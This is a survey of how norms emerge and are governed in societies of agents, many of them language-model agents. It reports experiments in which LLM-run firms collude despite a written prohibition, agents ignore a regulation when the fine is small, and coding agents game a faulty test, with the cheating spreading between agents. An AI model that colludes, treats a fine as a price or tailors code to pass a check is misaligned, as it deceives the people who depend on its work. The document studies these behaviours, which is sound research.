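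None of these experiments tests crowding out among agents. In the bargaining game, Zaman and colleagues did not let a norm of honesty emerge before imposing the penalty, and they ran the penalty-free games separately, so the results do not show what happens after a penalty ends. A drop in lying also does not rule out crowding out, because an incentive can work and still weaken another motive, as the German bonus did. The experiments with promises involved one model working alone, so there were no peers whose sanctions could decline.

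Researchers could adapt the design of the Haifa day-care study to a society of language-model agents. They could let several groups establish a norm and sanction violations themselves, then introduce a small fine in some randomly chosen groups and later cancel it. If agents sanctioned each other less once the fine began, that would be evidence that they had left enforcement to the authority. If agents violated the norm more often while their peers sanctioned as before, they might be treating the fine as a price. The researchers would still need to test whether the agents were recalling the Haifa study from their training data, for example by using an unfamiliar norm and avoiding the word "fine".

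## Written prohibitions and emergent conduct among language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can develop practices that nobody programmed and that an authority may later want to forbid. Writing the prohibition into the agents' instructions takes the least effort, but in two experiments from 2026 many agents followed the forbidden practice anyway. The practice was profitable in one experiment, and in the other the agents saw that it passed an official check.

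### How practices form without a rule

An early demonstration came from Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*. They used Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language-model agents. Some residents were "norm entrepreneurs", who started with personal standards, such as "no smoking indoors", and wanted others to adopt them. Standards spread in four steps:

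1. The language model writes each entrepreneur's standards to suit its character and rates their importance from 1 to 100.
2. An agent that sees someone breach one of its standards can start a conversation about it. Entrepreneurs always do so, while other agents decide according to their personality.
3. The listener looks for a standard in the conversation. Before adopting it, the listener checks that it matches what the speaker said and does not repeat or contradict a standard it already holds.
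4. Agents take their adopted standards into account when they plan their day.

In every run, all the agents came to accept and follow some standards, and conflicts almost disappeared. One habitual smoker gradually accepted the indoor smoking ban and later reminded another resident of it. But Ren and colleagues had built every step into the agents. Anagnou and Salge object that such work studies norms that researchers put in rather than those that language models produce by themselves.

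*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game in which two agents each picked a name, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. The prompt did not mention that the agents belonged to a population. The study tested four models from 2023 and 2024. With three of them, all 24 agents used the same name by about the fifteenth round. In a closer test of one model, Llama 3.1, agents repeated their choice 99 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97 per cent of the time after a mismatch.

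The populations also favoured some names, although individual agents initially did not. When the options were the letters Q and M, a new Llama 3.1 agent chose M 51 per cent of the time, but all 40 populations settled on M. The bias appeared only after some experience, so testing a single agent without any history would have missed it. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45 per cent.

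Critics objected that the models might be reproducing training text about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that biases emerged even when individual agents started without any. Knowing the game might help agents converge, but it does not indicate which letter will win.

### How many agents it takes to change a convention

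Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents committed to always using the rival name were needed to overturn an established name. Populations favoured the name M.

| Model | Population | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

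A simplified example shows why a minority can be enough to change the name a group uses. Suppose that 5 of 24 agents are committed to a new name, and that each of the others uses whichever name was more common among its last five partners. By chance, about 7 per cent of the others will have met mostly committed agents, so they switch. Their partners then meet the new name more often. Each time the agents have met five more partners, the share that has switched rises, from 7 to 13, 19, 26 and 35 per cent, until almost everyone uses the new name. With only two committed agents, the share stays below 1 per cent.

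An authority could use this process by placing its own agents in a society. It would need to test the models in use, because the number of agents required varies so much between them, and also the intended direction of change. The Llama 3.1 population switches from Q to M by itself, but switching it from M to Q takes ten agents out of 24. The authority might then have to leave those agents in place permanently, since a population that uses Q drifts back to M.

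Anyone else who can add agents could change the convention in the same way. Shymanski and colleagues caution that language-model agents behave inconsistently in social simulations, so thresholds from a naming game may not carry over to other tasks.

### A market that two firms can divide

In the naming game, agents lose nothing by switching to a new name once everyone else has. An authority faces more resistance when the existing practice is profitable. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied such a practice in a Cournot market, a model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. A language model runs each of the two firms, and both firms can make products A and B. Each firm sees past quantities, prices and profits and keeps notes for later rounds, but cannot message its competitor.

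The experiment follows a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. In that study, the price of each product was 100 minus half of the total quantity, and a unit cost 40 or 50 to make. Suppose that firm 1 makes A for 40 and B for 50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. These are the profits per round:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both products | 1,444 | 1,444 | 63 | 63 |
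| Each makes only its cheaper product | 1,800 | 1,800 | 70 | 70 |
| Firm 1 also enters firm 2's market | 2,000 | 1,200 | 70 | 60 |

In Lin and colleagues' study, firms with different costs divided the market in all ten runs, although nobody had instructed them to. When the firms divide the market, both earn more and buyers pay higher prices. Either firm could gain 200 in a single round by entering the other's market, but its competitor could retaliate in the next round, so both have a reason to stay out.

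Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rate each run's collusion from tier 0 to tier 4. The tier depends on how far the firms specialise, and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with competition. In the example, a competing firm makes 64 per cent of its output in its cheaper product. A run counts as severe collusion, tier 4, if that share rises above about 84 per cent for either firm.

### A prohibition and a system of sanctions

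The researchers compared three conditions. In one, the firms' prompts contained no rule about competition. In another, the prompt prohibited coordinating output with competitors, specialising in some products while leaving others to a competitor, and restricting output to raise prices. The prompt also included a warning that someone might monitor the firm's decisions, but the researchers did not penalise violations.

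In the remaining condition, the firms were subject to public rules that two conventional programs enforced. After each round, one program checked the market for signs of collusion, such as specialisation or simultaneous changes in output. The other applied the published consequences:

- A firm first receives a warning, which costs it nothing.
- If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35 per cent of its profit for the round, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent. The minimum is $200.
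- As a last resort, the program removes it from the market for several rounds.
- A firm that behaves competitively for two rounds earns a credit that can lower its fines, and it can regain good standing.

Each round, both firms received a notice of their own status and their competitor's. Firms under review or penalty also received advice to make both products. These notices were much clearer than the sanctions in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, where agents had to guess which norm they had broken.

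Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six configurations. In three configurations, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash ran both firms. In the other three, two different models competed.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Public rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

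Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The prohibition lowered it in four and raised it in two, so it brought no reliable improvement. When Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, the mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 under the prohibition, but when GPT-5 Mini ran them, it rose from 2.9 to 3.6.

One reason may be that the prohibition competed with other instructions in the same prompt, which told the firm to maximise long-run profit and to settle on an allocation once it was confident that no other was more profitable. A firm with lower costs for one product also has an innocent reason to make more of it, and the prohibition did not specify how much specialisation was too much.

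The comparison also favoured the sanctions, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines and credits through trial runs before collecting the final results but tested only one wording of the prohibition. More specific wording, such as a required minimum output of each product, might have worked better.

### Whether the sanctions changed a norm or only payoffs

The researchers designed the sanctions to work on firms that care only about profit. They argue that collusion stops paying when

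*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the loss from the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from collusion. This is the expected-cost rule without peer sanctions or guilt. In the example, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 per round, and the lowest fine takes 630 of its 1,800. Collusion therefore stops paying if the chance of a fine in each round is above 56 per cent. When the fine takes the whole profit, a chance of 20 per cent is enough. In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe the primary goal as shifting the "payoff landscape" of groups of agents.

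The enforcement record suggests that firms responded more to penalties than to a standard they had accepted. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. If the firms had adopted a norm of fair competition from the published rules, most runs should have needed no intervention. However, a norm might have formed gradually while the fines were in force.

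The design cannot show whether the firms adopted a norm or only responded to changed payoffs, because the sanctions stayed in force until the end of each run. If the researchers had abolished the sanctions halfway through and the firms had then returned to dividing the market, the sanctions would have changed only payoffs. If the firms had continued to compete, they might have adopted a norm, or they might have been following old notes that recommended making both products. Erasing some firms' notes would help to distinguish these two explanations.

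How much of the improvement came from payoffs is also uncertain. The notices gave practical advice that the written prohibition lacked, and no condition included the notices without fines. Some firms may have diversified simply because a notice advised them to.

It is also unclear whether dividing the market was a norm. The threat of retaliation could count as peer enforcement, but Anagnou and Salge also require that repeated runs can end differently. When each firm has lower costs for a different product, the costs largely determine which firm takes which product. Firms with equal costs would be a better test, because either could take either product.

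The collusion tier also leaves out one form of collusion. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of both products. Neither firm specialises or dominates a product, so the run would be in tier 0. Yet the price of both products is 70, as in a divided market, and each firm earns 1,500, more than under competition. Average total profit fell from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 with sanctions, but this partly reflects the fines. Prices and total output would show more directly whether buyers benefited.

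### A regulation with a small fine

Written rules are more effective when they require a specific act. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend a printer toner supplier for a company. The prompt contained an environmental regulation that required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and did not mention a fine, ten models complied in every trial, and the other two complied in 96 and 83 per cent of trials.

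The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48 per cent, while five models still complied every time. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but these two drops are too large to be chance.

Okamoto and colleagues interpret the result as the effect seen at the Haifa day-care centres, where people treat a fine as the price of doing what is prohibited. But the added text also disclosed that the authorities rarely checked and that the fine was no larger than the saving. A model might have complied at first because it expected a worse penalty, as Gneezy and Rustichini suggested for entirely selfish parents. Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time when audits were likely and the fine was $7,200.

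Reports of what happened to other companies also affected compliance. When the prompt described the regulation and the small fine without commanding compliance, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 per cent of trials. Adding that another company had been fined raised this to 92 per cent. Adding instead that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the change was statistically significant in only two models. Because every agent worked alone, the study does not show how a practice spreads between agents.

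### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how a forbidden practice spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to particular tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

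In many experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. These results come from several experiments, so only the large differences matter.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
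| Record with only honest work | 4% |
| Record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Cheat after review by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Rejection reduced copying, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of cheating. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. The record also shows them how to cheat, because it contains code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Rejected cheats stay in the record too, which may explain why rejection did so little to prevent copying. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

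Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions explaining that the check accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who were given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

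The written rule forbade cheating, but the official check accepted it. Many agents followed the check rather than the rule. Vaid describes the accepted work as providing a group norm, but this would not be a norm under Anagnou and Salge's definition, because the agents copied one another without rewarding or punishing anybody.

The effect of a single accepted cheat varied widely by model. It raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold in other settings, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

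Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem, even though its record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of them did so, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared, and the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

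### Spread through a network, and warnings against it

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code.

A single planted cheater can cause cheating to spread, but does not always do so. On one problem, the cheating rate rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those with none. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater.

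Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14 per cent of the time, compared with only 2 of 314 agents that saw an empty record. Seeing honest attempts fail may weaken a rule even before anyone breaks it openly.

Warnings from peers reduced cheating. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent when honest agents warned the others about the faulty test and 30 per cent when they stayed silent. In a smaller team with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

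The official label made warnings less effective. After the same warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label. The authority weakened peer enforcement without imposing a penalty, which theories of crowding out by fines do not cover. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before any work is accepted. Letting honest agents get an acceptance reversed might also help.

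### Conventions in shared online spaces

Agents also formed conventions outside such experiments in 2026, when large groups working on unrelated tasks came into contact in shared online spaces. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two cases with the way people organise themselves in disasters. The agents named themselves and developed common ways of addressing messages. Some began assigning tasks, which others carried out, while still others declined to take part or challenged their peers. After incidents of impersonation, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender.

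In one group, agents also shared a false belief about the rules. They expected someone to judge their work by inspecting the records of how they had done it, and they passed this expectation on to one another and put great effort into acting on it. The scoring included no such inspection. Agents that learn the rules from their peers can thus converge on a rule that no authority made.

The evidence is limited. Simon worked from published investigations, and the investigators warned that their automated analysis might overstate how well the agents coordinated. Agents independently invented the same way of addressing messages several times, perhaps because they had similar training or instructions. If every group would arrive at the same convention, that convention would not meet Anagnou and Salge's requirement that a norm could have turned out differently.

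Some agents in large populations caution their peers without being told to. *Governance by Design* (2026) treats these warnings as a resource for governance, but considers them unreliable and invisible to human overseers without institutional support. It proposes formal channels through which agents can escalate such concerns. In Vaid's teams, such a channel could have carried an honest agent's warning to whoever controlled the "accepted" label, instead of leaving the warning to compete with the label.

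## How agents' conduct changes the imposed rules

*Emergence and enforcement of social behavior* (Dignum and Dignum, 2009) describes a cycle in which norms shape behaviour and behaviour generates norms. In its example, a simulation of a flooded city, the authorities order residents to leave by bus, but people who see their neighbours driving away may take their own cars too. The simulation's designer compares the residents' behaviour with the rules and changes the rules by hand. Other researchers have automated parts of this work through norm synthesis, which constructs or revises explicit rules from observed conduct and conflicts.

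### From a practice to a law

*Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) divides the process into three steps: identifying an emerging pattern of behaviour, evaluating whether it is beneficial, and encouraging or discouraging it. Writing the pattern into law is one way to encourage it.

Totals and averages can show that something has changed, but not whose conduct changed it. A rise in the average price may come from collusion or from higher costs. Another method is to describe a practice in advance as a sequence of simple events and have a program search for that sequence. In a British greeting, for example, one agent extends a hand, another grips it, and both shake. The program will miss any practice that nobody thought to describe. Data mining can find unforeseen patterns in records of what agents did, but somebody still has to decide which patterns matter.

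The evaluation of a norm depends on whose interests count. For example, sellers and buyers would judge collusion between pricing algorithms differently. If a society has agreed goals, the authority can simulate the society with and without the norm and compare the results. If it has no agreed goals, Haynes and colleagues suggest a group decision, such as a vote.

British seat belts illustrate the last step. New cars had to have belts from 1967, and the government ran campaigns with popular public figures in the 1970s, but no more than 40 per cent of drivers wore them. In 1983 a law introduced a fine for not wearing one, accompanied by intensive advertising. Belt use was about 40 per cent a month before the law took effect, 50 per cent the day before and 95 per cent the day after, and it has stayed near 95 per cent. The police could hardly have fined many drivers within a day, so the announcement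 must have changed behaviour. But the fine and the advertising came together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed.

Laws against duelling were much less successful than seat belt laws. Many army officers continued to duel because their peers considered it an obligation. Drivers faced no such pressure from other drivers to leave their seat belts off.

### Agents that request a new rule

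Most automated methods change the rules for the benefit of the system without consulting the agents. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, let the agents start the process. In their simulated building, eight agents want to visit two rooms. Two programs called synthesisers revise the rules, and each is responsible for some of the agents. A further program, the Oracle, gives final approval. A revision takes seven steps:

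1. An agent enters a room and learns that there is a violation. It leaves and tells its synthesiser what it did, what happened and what it had expected.
2. The synthesiser checks that a change in the rules could solve the problem. If it is busy, it puts the request in a queue.
3. It collects a record of up to seven moments, namely the action and the three moments before and after it. The record covers only the agents in its care.
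4. A learning program searches for a change to the rules that would have avoided the problem.
5. The other synthesisers check whether their own agents could carry out the same action under the new rules, and vote accordingly.
6. If a majority approves, the Oracle compares the proposal with a list of changes it must reject.
7. If the proposal is not on the list, the new rules replace the old ones and the agent tries again.

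With only two synthesisers in the experiments, the majority in step 5 was a single vote.

The rules are written in InstAL, a language for describing which facts hold at each moment and how events change them. One rule adds the fact that an agent is in the room when it arrives. Under another, a room is over capacity whenever it has more occupants than its limit. A program can replay any sequence of events under these rules and determine who had permission to do what and which violations occurred.

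The learning program, XHAIL, receives the current rules, along with examples of facts that should or should not have held. It searches for changes that make the rules consistent with every example, and can add or delete whole rules or conditions within them. A person can read the resulting rules, unlike the weights of a neural network.

Suppose a room is limited to two agents, but the limit should not apply during meetings. The table compares two possible revisions when three agents are in the room.

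| Situation | Correct verdict | Current rule | Rule deleted | Exception added for meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, no meeting | Violation | Violation | No violation | Violation |
| Three agents in a meeting | No violation | Violation | No violation | No violation |

If the synthesiser's record contains only the meeting, both revisions fit, and XHAIL may delete the rule. An example of ordinary overcrowding would prevent the deletion. In the experiment, some synthesisers with too few examples proposed deleting the capacity rule, and the Oracle rejected the proposal.

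Morris-Martin and colleagues planted four kinds of error in the rules and ran the simulation eight times with each.

| Error | Correct revision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room commits a violation | Delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
| No rule registers that an arriving agent is in the room | Add the rule | 5 of 8 |
| The capacity limit applies during meetings | Add an exception | 8 of 8 |
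| The first-arrival rule, and an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 of 8 |

In three runs of the second experiment, the researchers had to stop the learning program because the synthesisers' incomplete records kept it from finishing. Complete records would have prevented this, but the program worked considerably faster with partial ones.

The agents in these experiments always obey the rules and assume that any violation they encounter is the fault of the rules. They therefore cannot tell a bad rule from a good one that inconveniences them. The vote does not correct this, because the synthesisers consider only whether their own agents could do the same thing. If a fire-safety limit kept most agents out of a room, most synthesisers would have reason to approve its removal. Only the Oracle's list would protect the limit, and only if somebody had foreseen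 the need to include it. *Evolving Normative Systems* (De Vos, 2025) still named norm evolution and self-governance as future work.

### Rules written by an observer

Agents from many different owners may be unable to take part in lawmaking. IRON, which Morales, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues introduced in 2013, can create norms for them just by observing what they do. As Morales (2015) explains in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, a regulator detects an undesirable situation, such as a collision, and creates a norm to prevent it. The regulator then evaluates the norm as agents follow or break it, and refines the whole set of norms. This resembles Silk's generator, but IRON also tests whether each norm is worth keeping.

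Haynes and colleagues use simple ratios to illustrate two measures of a norm, its effectiveness and its necessity. Suppose a norm requires cars to stop when another car approaches from the left. If cars comply ten times and achieve the desired result eight times, the norm's effectiveness is 0.8. If cars break it ten times and harm follows twice, its necessity is 0.2. A norm with low necessity may restrict agents for little benefit, though the ratio does not distinguish a scratch from a fatal crash.

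The regulator can measure a norm's necessity only if some agents break it, so it could not do so for an unbreakable law like the one in Silk.

*Applying IRON to a Virtual Community Scenario* reports that IRON produced norms that prevented collisions in simulated traffic, even when some cars did not comply. The paper then applies IRON to an online community, where it produced norms against uploading unwanted content. Users' complaints take the place of collisions, and the regulator creates a norm when enough users agree that one is needed. Later versions of IRON favour small sets of norms or norms that leave agents as much freedom as possible. Morris-Martin and colleagues object that IRON does not account for how norms depend on one another, and that its norms may not be stable if agents can gain by abandoning them.

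### Adjusting the fine

A rule may be sound but carry the wrong penalty. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020), in *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, keep the norm and change its sanction while the system runs. Their program records whether agents obey each norm and whether the society achieves its objective, such as smooth traffic. A Bayesian network, a model that links events by conditional probabilities, estimates how obedience relates to achieving the objective.

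Suppose traffic flows smoothly 90 per cent of the time when drivers obey a speed limit and 40 per cent of the time when they do not. The program should then try to increase compliance. If the figures were 50 and 60 per cent, a higher fine would probably make traffic worse.

The program also estimates the agents' preferences to predict which fine will work. Suppose that, of 100 drivers, 50 would pay up to €10 to speed, 30 would pay up to €40 and 20 would pay up to €200. If every offender has to pay, a fine of €41 makes 80 of them comply. If smooth traffic requires only 75 to comply, the €201 fine that would deter all 100 is unnecessary.

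The researchers devised six strategies for choosing revisions and tested them in a traffic simulator, where the program quickly found optimal revisions. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019) described an earlier version with two strategies, which reached a solution faster than methods that did not use the data.

Such a calculation does not allow for crowding out. If a new fine lowered compliance by displacing a social norm, a program that monitors only obedience and traffic flow might raise the fine. This could restore compliance while hiding the loss of the norm.

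### Why the right norm is hard to find

An objective such as avoiding crashes is not itself a usable norm, because drivers do not directly control whether they crash. The authority has to find conduct that it can prohibit instead. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, give the example of a steep street with a blind corner, where heavy trucks sometimes hit a barrier at the bottom. The authority has five records:

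| Record | Crash |
|---|---|
| A truck drives slowly down the street and leaves it | No |
| A car drives fast on the street | No |
| A truck drives fast elsewhere | No |
| A truck enters slowly, speeds up on the street and leaves it | Yes |
| A truck enters slowly and speeds up on the street | Yes |

A norm in this study has a condition that activates it, a prohibited or required state, and a deadline. One norm fits all five records: once a truck is on the street, it must not exceed 15 miles per hour until it leaves. A truck violates this norm in both records with a crash and in none of the others.

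Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, like finding a useful law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, so a fast general method is unlikely. The same is true of finding a set of norms, or the smallest change that makes an existing norm fit the records.

The number of possible norms grows extremely fast with the number of properties they can refer to. The truck example involves three properties: being on the street, being a truck and exceeding 15 miles per hour. These can combine in eight ways, which allows 256 descriptions for each of a norm's three parts. That makes about 34 million possible norms, counting both prohibitions and obligations. Adding one more property, such as whether the road is wet, raises the number to over 500 trillion.

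Despite this result, a search can still be fast, since many practical problems have a structure that makes them easier. But designers usually have to limit the search or accept an imperfect norm. Morris-Martin and colleagues limited the search by marking by hand which rules XHAIL could change and by using few agents. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose examining a limited number of candidates and choosing the one that classifies the most records correctly. Their *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* continues this work, using records of agents' behaviour to create and revise prohibitions.

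Accuracy alone may be a poor guide to choosing a norm, because one that classifies 95 of 100 records correctly may miss five crashes or prohibit five harmless journeys. Even if a norm fits every record, the conduct it prohibits may not have caused the harm, so the authority should keep testing the norm after adopting it.

### A legislature of language models

Language models can write laws without a formal rule language. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates an isolated town with one company and three labourers. The company tries to maximise profit, for example by cutting wages, demanding overtime or spending less on safety. The labourers' welfare depends on their cash, hours and wages, and on the company's safety spending. They can negotiate, strike, damage property or sue.

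The model DeepSeek-Chat makes the decisions for the company, the labourers and the legal system. A court decides whether an act broke an existing law and cannot penalise conduct that no law covers. If the court finds a violation, a separate component sets the penalty. At set intervals, a legislature reviews the lawsuits, especially those that no existing law covered, and adds, amends or repeals laws. The labourers thus influence the law through the lawsuits they bring.

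Each simulation covered four months, with two turns a month for each agent, and the researchers ran each setting six times.

| Legal system | Labourers' average welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 58.75 |
| No laws at first, but a legislature | 67.52 |
| Basic labour laws from the start, and a legislature | 74.72 |
| The same, but suing costs a fee and counts as absence from work | 69.63 |

At first, labourers without a legal system were slightly better off than those with a legislature that had not yet passed any laws. They protested, went on strike and damaged property, and the company made small concessions. It then tried to divide them by offering bonuses to individuals. In seven of eight such attempts, at most one labourer kept protesting.

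In the setting with a legislature, the company ignored the first lawsuits because there were no laws to enforce. The legislature began to close loopholes in the second month. After each new law, the company looked for another legal way to exploit the labourers, until the legislature had covered the most common ones.

A corrupt legal system strengthened the company instead. Wang and colleagues gave every ruling or law that favoured the labourers a 70 per cent chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The average number of lawsuits the labourers filed per run fell from 7 in the honest system to 3.66 in the corrupt one, while the company's average rose from 0.83 to 4.33.

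The results are suggestive at best. The standard deviations for the first two settings in the table are 11.80 and 7.21, and if these describe differences between runs, six runs are too few to rule out chance. The legislature may also have reproduced labour laws from its training data instead of working out rules from the cases. The simulation does not show whether the law weakened solidarity among the labourers. Testing this would require repealing the laws and seeing whether the labourers still protested together.

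### Detecting and tracing harmful practices

The authority may want to stop a harmful practice rather than write it into law. In Alqithami's supervision system, a harmful emergent norm is a persistent pattern of violations that no individual agent's program contains. For example, several trading programs might each just follow recent prices but together keep prices high.

The system detects such patterns by monitoring a stream of events for lasting changes. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total. Suppose it adds 1 for each violation, subtracts 0.1 at every step and never lets the total fall below zero. If violations occur in 5 per cent of steps, the total keeps returning to zero. If they rise to 30 per cent, the total grows by an average of 0.2 per step and reaches an alarm threshold of 10 after about 50 steps. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false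 alarms.

After an alarm, the system estimates which agents were responsible using a version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If prices rose only because programs A and B both raised theirs, each receives half the responsibility, and program C, whose actions made no difference, receives none. The supervisor can change the rewards or policies of the agents most responsible, and can also restrict their communication.

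In the simulations with adversarial agents, the median delay before detection was 71 steps, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 39 to 177. When 10 per cent of agents were adversarial, the system's first choice of culprit was correct 97 per cent of the time. An adversary that knows the threshold may try to stay just below it. The supervisor also detects only violations of standards the designers have declared, so it would miss a harmful practice that nobody anticipated.

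### Whether to write a norm down

Haynes and colleagues use the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain why societies turn social norms into law. People may disagree about what an unwritten norm requires, nobody can change it deliberately, and its enforcement depends on whoever happens to react. A legal system addresses these problems with rules about which norms count as law, how to change them and who judges violations.

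Written rules are especially useful to artificial agents that are new to a society, because these agents often infer rules that do not exist when they have to learn from others' behaviour. Written rules also help people, who can read and criticise them more easily than habits stored in the reward estimates of many programs.

However, a written rule may outlast the conditions that made it useful. In Cha, for example, a law fixing which cars give way would have kept the cars from reversing their convention when traffic changed. Written rules also give agents a reason to look for loopholes, as the company in *Law in Silico* did.

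Codification can also entrench the habits of a majority. Morris-Martin and colleagues describe a mechanism by Ghorbani and Bravo in which agents submit their strategies and the most popular one becomes an official rule. If 60 of 100 cars use the north–south road and each favours priority for its own road, this mechanism would make the other 40 wait every time. Popularity is an even worse guide when the practice is harmful. In some of Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat that had passed the official check, so a rule based on the majority's conduct would have allowed it.

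The harm that early codification can do depends on the norm. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right, so a law that fixes whichever side emerged first disadvantages nobody. If a practice favours one group or harms outsiders, the authority should evaluate it before making it law. Waiting too long also has drawbacks. *Governance by Design* argues that institutions for internet-wide agent societies are most effective if people design them before social patterns "calcify".

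The authority can also make a law easier to correct. Haynes and colleagues describe a system by Artikis in which agents can propose rule changes while the system runs, but the designer limits how far each change may depart from the current rule. With small steps, a stricter law is less likely to turn potential informants into offenders, but the same limit would slow the repeal of a harmful law. The authority could also let a law expire after a trial period unless it renews the law. If agents keep to the practice after the law lapses, the norm can sustain itself.
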